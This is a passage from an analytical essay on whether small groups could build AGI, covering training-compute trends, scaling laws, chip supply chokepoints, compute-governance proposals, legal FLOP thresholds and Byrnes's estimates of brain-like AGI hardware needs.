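The program's hardware is more relevant to whether a small group could build AGI. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. Those four were enough to play a game, but training took vastly more computing because DeepMind had to generate millions of games of self-play. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the training had used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. That comes to more than 10^23 FLOP. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a successor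 that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, as needing only the rules of a game and "copious hardware".

AlphaGo Zero counted against Hanson's belief that content matters more than architecture, but it did not support the idea that anybody could build such a system. Its design was simple enough for a small team, but training it required the resources of a very large company. Yudkowsky himself suggested that, if others could not reproduce it, the reason was either that Google's chips were not generally available or that DeepMind had rare expertise. Either would prevent a small outside group from copying the program, at least for a while.

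The same combination appeared in language models. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later wrote that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2020, which paired a very simple standard design with "tons of compute". Those models beat more specialised programs, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but they also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense. Neither man had focused mainly on the cost of training in their 2008 dispute.

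### Profitable breakthroughs and falling hardware costs

The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned the AlphaGo evidence in a 2021 conversation, which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published as a transcript. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how big a jump AlphaGo had been, and asked whether neural networks would show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs' strength over time. He also said that people had invested heavily in better software in general but very little in better Go programs, so a well-funded laboratory could make a lot of progress at Go quickly.

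Christiano argued more broadly in 2021 that outsiders are rarely the first to make profitable breakthroughs. If a method would earn billions, rich companies have a reason to look for it and to pay for weaker versions as soon as those are useful. By the time anyone can build AGI, these companies should already have built systems that are nearly as good. A small team would then have to beat an industry already spending heavily on the same problem. This adds a financial motive to Hanson's argument, which had relied mostly on how innovations accumulate and spread.

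The argument is weaker if companies don't recognise an idea as promising, or if the idea produces nothing useful until it is nearly complete. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects AGI to come from a different kind of algorithm, has disputed the argument. It also applies only to who builds AGI first, and others could still copy the method afterwards if the compute was cheap enough.

Others doubted that insight had driven AI's progress. Hanson expected few architectural breakthroughs, partly because he thought most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" similarly argued that growth in hardware explains more of AI's progress than growth in research labour.

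If that is right, hardware also affects how fast people find better software, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. A government that slowed the growth of computing power would then slow AI research as a whole. But a strong link between hardware and past progress does not show how much hardware AGI requires, because researchers might need huge machines to discover a method that runs on small ones.

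### Chip factories as a weak point

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern asked whether governments could slow the growth in computing power. Whole brain emulation needs a great deal of it, although the estimates Gwern cited ran from 10^18 to 10^43 FLOP/s, so anyone who wanted to delay emulation could try to delay better chips. The chip industry was concentrated, with fewer than fourteen companies doing most of the world's manufacturing. A 2012 presentation counted twenty manufacturers still able to make an old generation of chips, but only five able to make the newest.

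Gwern traced this concentration to cost. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and about $5 billion in 2010, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was planning one for 2015 at more than $26 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in modern money. A company can recover such an investment only by selling enormous numbers of chips. Labour makes up less than a tenth of the costs in newer factories, so a company gains little by moving to a country with low wages.

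If a government stopped chip research, manufacturers would still find some savings in their existing methods, but prices would soon stop falling. If it destroyed the chip factories, people would still know how to make advanced chips but could make them only in small, expensive batches. Gwern thought states, but not terrorists, could seriously damage these factories.

One obvious objection was that manufacturers would respond by building smaller factories in more places. Gwern replied that smaller factories would lose the large savings from mass production, so chips would be more expensive and improve more slowly, which was the purpose of the policy. In a forum discussion, one participant predicted that the major manufacturing countries would never agree to stop, and that China would continue even if the others agreed. The reply was that people had also expected nuclear weapons to spread to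 nearly every country within decades, and that advanced chips are even harder to make than bombs.

Nobody had ever seriously tried to slow Moore's law, and the American government had subsidised computing research during the Cold War. The law's sixty-year record therefore did not show that it would hold if someone tried to slow it. In the essay, Gwern argued that slowing it was feasible but did not claim to have shown that this would be a good idea, and acknowledged that slower economic growth leads to deaths.

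But the policy would have done little about the kind of AI Yudkowsky feared. Gwern recognised that AGI built from new software might need much less computing power than an emulated brain, and that slower hardware would make such an AGI more likely to come first. If the price of compute halved every three years instead of every eighteen months, a small group that needed a thousand times as much compute as it could afford would have to wait about thirty years instead of fifteen. But the slowdown would not delay a group that already owned a powerful enough machine.

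Slower chip progress would still help somewhat in that last case, because the compute overhang would grow more slowly and less capable teams would wait longer for hardware powerful enough to make up for their gaps in understanding. Neither effect would stop a team that already had the right method. Existing computers would also keep running until they wore out, even if every chip factory closed.

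Control of the factories could prevent a small group from building AGI only if AGI needed more chips than the group could buy, rent or steal. Gwern's essay gave no evidence that AGI would need that many. That evidence came later, from scaling laws and the rising cost of training the most capable models.

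## The case that scarce computing power makes restraint enforceable

From 1959 to 2012, the compute used to train leading AI systems doubled about every two years, roughly as fast as Moore's law. After 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year. Both figures come from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute". Better chips explained part of the faster growth, but most of it came from developers who had learned to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

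If compute grows only because chips improve, everybody's computers improve together, and a small group stays a fixed number of years behind the largest laboratory. But the group falls further behind every year if the growth comes from the laboratory's increased spending. At the 2018 rate, the largest training runs would grow a thousandfold in less than three years, while a group with a fixed budget would need fifteen to twenty years to get the same increase through Moore's law.

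OpenAI also listed recent results that had needed little compute, including the Transformer, which took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP to train. GPT-3, which used the same basic design three years later, took about 40,000 times as much. A small team could therefore discover something important, as Yudkowsky had expected, but getting the most out of the Transformer took a large company's money.

Sutton (2019) concluded in *The Bitter Lesson*, from seventy years of AI research, that general methods that use computation win in the end, and by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if their compute were fixed, so they build their own knowledge into a program to get better results soon. Compute then becomes much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, was disputing the view that progress in AI depended mainly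 on new insights. But the essay supports only half of the case for restraint, since cheaper compute eventually helps small groups too.

### What more compute buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how much a language model improves with more compute. They trained models of many sizes and recorded each one's error at predicting the next word of a text. The error followed a power law, one of several regularities now known as scaling laws. If *L* is the error, *C* the training compute and *k* a constant, then

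*L* = *k* × *C*^(−0.05)

as long as the developer increases the model's size and its data in the right proportions. The exponent is very small. Ten times as much compute reduces the error by only about 11%, and halving it takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times as much.

Even small reductions in this error can go with large gains in ability. Training compute rose about 160-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which by the formula should have cut the error by about 22%. Given a few examples, GPT-3 could do many tasks that GPT-2 did badly or not at all. Nobody has found a formula that reliably predicts ability from error.

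The curve appealed to companies because they could use small experiments to estimate how well a much larger model would predict text, then decide whether to pay for it. A competitor using the same method would have to spend a similar amount to match the result. However, the curve is flat, which limits what the leader gains. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only about 12% higher. The curve also describes only one method, and a better method can reach the same error with less compute.

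### Counting the operations

For models of this kind, the compute for a training run is approximately

*C* = 6*ND*

where *N* is now the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets, and *D* is the number of tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, in the training text. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, so the total is six.

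GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the resources going into AI, lists almost the same figure and estimates that the run cost about $2 million.

A rough calculation can convert such numbers into amounts of equipment. Nvidia's H100, a chip that sold for about $34,000 at its release in 2022, can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Chips rarely reach their top speed in training, so in its 2018 analysis OpenAI assumed a third of that speed when it lacked better information. At that rate, one H100 performs about 10^22 FLOP in six months. The table also uses a power figure from Sastry and colleagues, 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, excluding cooling and networking between servers.

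| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for six months | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 30 | 40 kilowatts | $1 million |
| The EU's legal threshold | 10^25 | 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | $33 million |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2,000 | 2.6 megawatts | $70 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 49,000 | 62 megawatts | $1.7 billion |

Training for longer is a poor substitute for having more chips. With a hundredth of the hardware, the Grok 4 run would take fifty years, and a developer who started later with newer chips would finish long before then. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects that this source of growth could run out around 2027.

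### The largest runs and who can pay for them

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate. The run cost about $500 million, counting only the share of the equipment's life that it used. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If both trends held from Grok 4 onward, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP and cost roughly $3 billion.

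OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three months of training on that many H100s would come to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the chips OpenAI used were a newer, faster generation. Nvidia's chief executive has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 online for what comes next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

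The final training run takes only part of the compute a developer needs. Most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and a newcomer without the leaders' know-how would presumably need many experiments too. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

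Very few organisations spend on that scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the frontier developers, the few organisations that train the most capable models of their time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (the name xAI took after merging with SpaceX) 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

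A somewhat larger group can train models that need less compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers, including the French start-up Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. If only twelve actors could build AGI and each decided independently, an agreement not to build it would have a 90% chance of holding provided each had no more than about a 0.9% chance of breaking it. That is demanding but conceivable, while requiring the same 90% chance with ten thousand actors would be absurd.

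The number of organizations that *could* train a frontier model is harder to establish than the number that do. Many governments and large companies could find $500 million. The world also has far more hardware than one run requires. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, of which the five developers probably used less than half. By the calculation behind the table, that total would be enough for more than 300 simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimates that a single site could complete more than 20 such runs every month.

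Compute is therefore scarce for most people because a few companies hold most of it and keep buying more. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) have about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Annual capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output. A newcomer has to compete with that spending for a limited supply of chips. But this stock of compute is also an overhang of the kind that worried writers before 2020, because its owners could put a new method to use at once.

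Running a model for many users also takes a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a frontier model might need a few dozen chips, but OpenAI has around one billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that running models took about half of the company's compute in 2025. Someone who stole a frontier model could run a few copies cheaply, but would need far more hardware to serve as many people as OpenAI does.

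### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues are the main source for the argument that these facts make AI governable. They propose compute governance, which means steering AI development by tracking or limiting chips and large training runs. They argue that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled people because it can be detected, measured and withheld from particular users, and because very few firms can produce it. They also explain why rules on the use of a finished model would not be enough to prevent the worst dangers. A thief or a hostile state could copy the model and run it on a modest number of machines, which would be extremely difficult to find, so the authorities have to act before the model exists.

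Large training runs are detectable because they need so much electricity, cooling and building work. In 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide could draw more than 100 megawatts. The largest site has since grown to the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Epoch AI tracks large data centres using satellite images and building permits, and in November 2026 it estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the largest site's capacity. Epoch AI has no right to inspect these sites, so a government with an intelligence service should be able to do better.

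However, outsiders cannot tell how many sites they have missed. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, or spread a training run across many places. Larger sites are harder to hide. A 62-megawatt facility for Grok 4 would be difficult to conceal, but reaching 10^25 FLOP in six months takes 1.2 megawatts, about what a thousand American homes use. Even if outsiders find a data centre, they cannot tell from the building what its chips are doing. Most data centres do other work as well, so an inspector would need the owner's records or some way to monitor the machines.

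Compute is *excludable* because whoever has the chips can stop others from using them. Nobody can do the same with a published algorithm, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a government could cut off much of their compute through the few companies that rent it to them. But renting also lets outsiders use chips they could never buy, so exclusion depends on the rental companies knowing their customers.

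Smuggling is the strongest evidence against the view that it is easy to keep people from getting chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is more than SpaceXAI was using at the time. This shows that a major power can lose track of a very large number of chips, but not that one small group could quietly collect 49,000 of them, because the smuggled chips went to many buyers in a very large country.

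An inspector can easily quantify the hardware in a room by counting the chips and looking up their speed. Measuring a finished training run from outside is much harder. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring training compute from a model's test scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times too high. Historical figures can differ even more. Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than one two-hundredth of the figure implied by OpenAI's 2018 comparison. A law based on training compute therefore has to rely on developers' own records and on someone who can check them.

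A limit set in FLOP becomes easier to reach as developers train with less precise numbers, even without a better algorithm, unless the rules specify the precision. Developers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. Most of these gains have probably already happened, since there is little room to go below 4 bits.

### From lithography machines to data centres

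The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain. The designer of a modern AI chip sends the design to a factory, where lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits smaller than a virus onto silicon. Advanced packaging then joins the processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that can keep them supplied with data. The finished chips go into data centres. Epoch AI and the chip overview cited above give the current shares.

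| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of advanced capacity, and nearly all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Most of the supply |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Nearly all |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 66% of AI computing capacity in use |
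| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | About 71% of AI compute |

When Gwern considered slowing Moore's law, five manufacturers could still make the newest generation of chips. Several stages of production are now chokepoints, controlled by so few firms that a government could monitor or close them. The main exception is Huawei, which designs its own AI chips and has them made through a separate supply chain. It accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

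This concentration means that fewer parties have to cooperate. Yudkowsky thought that halting AI would require everyone's agreement, because anyone with a computer might defect. If AGI needs very large numbers of advanced chips, the Dutch or Taiwanese government could stop most new supply by itself, and a few governments together could control nearly all of it. But they would have to be willing, and all of them profit from the industry. A government that cut off supply would also face intense pressure from countries that depend on it.

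Restricting some stages of chip production would also disrupt other industries less than restricting others. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers outside China used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production. The rest of that processor production went into products such as phones and ordinary computers. A government could therefore limit packaging or memory for AI without closing the factories that make chips for those products.

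Sastry and colleagues add that supply is slow to increase, but this is true of only some stages of production. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold many chips) a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. A stage that can grow almost fivefold in two years may not remain a chokepoint if another country decides to invest in it. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is a more durable chokepoint because it took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

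Designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Developers usually stop using a chip for frontier training about four years after its release because better ones have come out. If governments kept better chips from coming out, the old ones would remain the best available, so restraint would also have to cover the data centres that hold them.

### Legal thresholds

Several laws already use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's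 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold in a law on frontier developers that September. None of these rules limits how large a model anyone can train. But they could make a future limit easier to enforce, because developers have to count their training compute and governments have a reason to hire people who can check it.

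A fixed threshold covers more models each year. The first GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice as much training compute as the EU's threshold, while Grok 4 used about fifty times as much. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. To keep pace with frontier training compute, which grows fivefold a year, lawmakers would have to raise a threshold tenfold about every seventeen months. But then the rules would no longer cover some models once considered dangerous enough to regulate, even though those models had not become any safer.

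Compute is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, because it got better returns from extra training, done after the main run, that teaches a model to reason through problems. A threshold could therefore exempt the more capable of two models. Narrow systems can be dangerous at much smaller scales, which is why the American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Nobody knows what threshold a prohibition on AGI should use.

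### The kind of AGI this case assumes

The case for enforceable restraint assumes that AGI will come from very large neural networks that need tens of thousands of advanced chips to train, and that this requirement will stay high for as long as the restraint has to last. But better methods and chips keep reducing the cost of a given ability, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's inexpensive models have shown. Governments could update a limit on computing power to keep up with gradual reductions, at least for a while, but a sudden reduction would be much harder to handle.

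OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the release of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether the model met their definition. If he is right, more than 100,000 chips are enough to train an AGI with 2026 methods, but it doesn't follow that so many are necessary. The scaling laws don't establish a minimum either, because they describe only how one family of methods improves with compute. If another method could produce AGI with a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute, about fifty H100s would be enough, and they would fit in seven servers that nobody would notice.

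## The case that a far cheaper kind of AI is still to be found

Steven Byrnes, who disputed Christiano's argument about profitable breakthroughs, thinks that such a method exists but that nobody has found it yet. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) defends most of the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

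He uses "AGI" to mean an AI that could write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. He believes language models won't be able to do this, "not soon, not ever", but he doesn't argue for that belief in the essay and says he could be wrong.

### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a single learning algorithm that starts out random and is more or less the same throughout, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. The same design later produced farming, science and rockets, though it had not evolved for any of them. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that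 language models lack it, and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

Byrnes expects an AI with this core to need only about one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, even to train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the EU's threshold. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

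He also thinks that perhaps only 0 to 30 person-years of work separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes attributes the difference to the way language models learn, which is mostly by imitating human writing. This gives useful results early but tends to level off near what people already know. A brain-like AI would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did, and most of the difficulty would lie in reaching human understanding at all. He points out that deaf children in Nicaragua created their own sign language without any grammatical language to copy, and argues that an AI that could learn like that would already have nearly everything it needed to go further.

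If so, governments would get almost no warning. The new AI would look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence, and its developers would not need to sell a product to pay for a data centre. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors could train it once the method is known. He thinks knowing where all the giant data centres are and what code they run would help only marginally.

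He thinks regulation of the research itself is too unlikely to be worth discussing, because the people he worries about experiment with toy models and publish their results online. He also fears that campaigns against language models help these researchers, who can truthfully say they don't like language models either.

### How many operations a brain performs

Byrnes made the hardware estimate two years earlier, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He asked how much compute people would need, about three years after the method became widely known, to *run* an AGI as good at inventing science as the mathematician John von Neumann.

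He started from a report by Joe Carlsmith that estimates the brain's computation from its parts. Neurons send electrical spikes to each other across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each passes on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per event, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

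Byrnes thought Carlsmith was being too cautious. The higher synapse count seemed to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from rounding several figures up at once. He also suspected that much of what happens at a synapse amounts to simple logic, so he allowed 1 FLOP per event:

(10^13 to 10^14 events per second) × (1 FLOP per event) = 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU at the time, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

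Byrnes regarded even 10^14 as a very conservative upper limit, because a program need not imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to imitate a 1990 Super Nintendo console faithfully, although the console itself ran at about 3 megahertz. Rougher imitations ran the same games well on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes guessed that a similar shortcut for the brain might cut the computation by a factor of 100, but said he was giving no justification for the number. Using this shortcut would require knowing what the neurons are computing, which nobody knows.

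### The memory argument and its corrections

An AGI also has to store what it knows and read it quickly enough. Byrnes argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, despite its 100 trillion synapses. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge language models have, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3 might compress to 100 gigabytes and contain a hundred times as much of this knowledge as any one person. By that estimate, a tenth of the cortex would hold about 1 gigabyte, and all of it about 10. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would reach about the same total. The RTX 4090 can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second.

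Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC from January 2023 could run human-level AGI at human speed, and 85% that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. His main reason for doubt was that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use brute force instead. He also thought his memory argument might be confused, in which case an AGI could need 10 to 100 terabytes.

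In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. He raised his limit on human memory to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also accepted that he had been careless about the difference between what a brain knows and the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one builds up.

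He left his probabilities unchanged, but the corrections weaken the case for a single GPU. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, about a quarter of the new 100-gigabyte figure, and could read that much data only ten times a second. Byrnes expects most memories to be dormant at any moment, which would help, but nobody can check that without the algorithm.

Others thought he had misjudged the hardware. One commenter pointed out that GPUs reach their advertised speed only when multiplying large blocks of numbers. Most possible connections in the brain are missing, so a GPU would waste much of its computation on zeros and spend most of its time waiting for data. The commenter estimated that running a brain-sized model would therefore take about 100 RTX 4090s. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, estimated that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. At the H100's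 launch price, these would cost $34 million, which a start-up with investors could afford but a hobbyist could not.

### Estimates far above and below

At the time of Byrnes's post, the median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that running AGI would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. That is about 3,600 RTX 4090s. Byrnes suspected that the forecasters were assuming no important new algorithms. He also noted that Metaculus defined AGI much less strictly than he did, and that an enlarged language model might meet its definition by brute force, so his estimate and theirs may be for different kinds of AI.

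Yudkowsky gave a much lower estimate in a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo. He said a superintelligence could probably get human-equivalent intelligence to run at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if humans eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, though he thought this might take a hundred or a thousand years.

The 286 claim is hard to reconcile with the chip's speed. Video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second has about nine million pixels a second, and a 286 ran at roughly ten million clock cycles a second, so even a few operations on each pixel would be too many. Byrnes adds that the chip could address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he doubts could hold enough knowledge to cope with the world. The 1995 estimate is harder to refute, but it concerns the limit of what people could achieve after centuries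 of improvement, so it has little bearing on a treaty meant to last for decades. Byrnes didn't think it mattered much for policy whether an AGI needed an RTX 4090 or less computing power. About 130,000 of the cards had already been sold, mostly to individuals, so AGI would be about equally hard to control in either case.

### A lifetime of brain computation

All these figures are for running an AGI. One way to estimate the compute needed for training is to multiply the brain's computing rate per second by the roughly 10^9 seconds in its first thirty years. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay put the cost of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at roughly $200,000 and expected it to fall to about $30,000 within five years. The table uses the 2025 price.

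| Estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP in 30 years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, low end | 10^13 | 10^22 | $7,000 |
| Byrnes, high end | 10^14 | 10^23 | $70,000 |
| Carlsmith, median | 10^15 | 10^24 | $700,000 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 10^26 | $70 million |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^26 | $200 million |

By Carlsmith's median estimate, the training run for Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. If that is roughly right, frontier developers have had enough compute for years and lack the right method, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008. The amounts of compute in the top three rows of the table would also be too small to be covered by any law that starts at 10^25 FLOP.

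In her influential 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra gave this approach only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She assumed that computers would probably need about 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, which raises the median to 10^27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's training run. One of her reasons was that existing models need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She also thought that if a lifetime's computation were enough, some rich company would probably have built transformative AI already.

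Byrnes answered in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) that the data requirements of present methods are little evidence of what a different method would need, and that companies can't run an algorithm nobody has discovered. He also thought the factor of 1,000 was applied in the wrong direction. Thirty neurons wired in a loop can produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer can get the same rhythm from one line of code computing a sine wave. These replies are good if the brain uses a fundamentally different algorithm that people can understand and write down, which the post assumes without offering evidence.

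The comparison with a lifetime also matters for who could train an AGI. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. At the human ratio, almost anyone who could run an AGI could also train one. Few could at Karnofsky's ratio, but Byrnes expects the trained model to leak eventually, and modifying a leaked model takes far less compute than training a new one.

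### Whether the brain shows that the method is easy to find

The brain shows that a machine using about 20 watts can be generally intelligent, but not that people will soon understand how. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's layers do, and Byrnes himself says that decades of work and billions of dollars have not settled the matter. He guesses that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years. A commenter replied that neuroscience is an old field, and that without the success of language models there would be no compelling reason to expect the breakthrough within ten years. Another answered that a lifetime's worth of computation has only recently become cheap, so researchers can now run many experiments on that scale, but still gave AGI only about a 20% chance within a decade if progress in language models stalled.

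The small genome limits how long the brain's design can be, but it doesn't show that the search will be easy. Even a random password of only ten bytes might take about 10^24 attempts to guess. Evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years, and on one view that search was a kind of training whose results each newborn brain inherits. If so, counting only thirty years of brain computation would leave out most of the computation required.

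Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned some features of the brain, but thinks a small team could find suitable settings by trial and error. Researchers also have an advantage over evolution because they can examine a working brain. He expects that once they understand the brain's general principle, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details.

If evolution's search took most of the compute, the first team may need a huge amount of compute or many years of research, but later teams could copy the result, just as a child does not have to repeat evolution. Counting evolution as training therefore gives a reason to expect the method to be found later, or by a richer developer, but much less reason to think it would keep needing a lot of compute once found.

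The core may also consist of many ideas. One commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably contains many separate improvements, because evolution generally keeps changes that are useful by themselves. If there were twenty and each was hard to discover, researchers would build several weaker versions first, and governments would get some warning. Another commenter replied that inventors improved the steam engine gradually, but engineers who copied a modern one part by part might have nothing that worked until they added the last piece.

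### Whether existing methods have already caught up

Some people doubt that the brain still holds a secret that would let AI use far less compute. One commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". In the discussion of Byrnes's hardware post, someone estimated that the brain's language areas use 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP over a lifetime, compared with 3 × 10^23 for training GPT-3. By these figures, the brain uses only 30 to 300 times less compute, although GPT-3 learned from nearly a thousand times as much language. Byrnes disputes that the language areas and language models compute the same thing.

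The evidence from rival designs is also ambiguous. Several newer architectures, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, match the transformer but don't substantially beat it. The commenter who cited Millidge inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most progress comes from scale. Someone else replied that the limit might come from the whole approach. These designs process text differently, but developers train all of them in much the same way. Their similar results are evidence against a thousandfold reduction in compute from another architecture of this kind, but they are weak evidence about an algorithm that learns in some other way, because nobody has a working one to compare.

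### Whether a large developer would get there first

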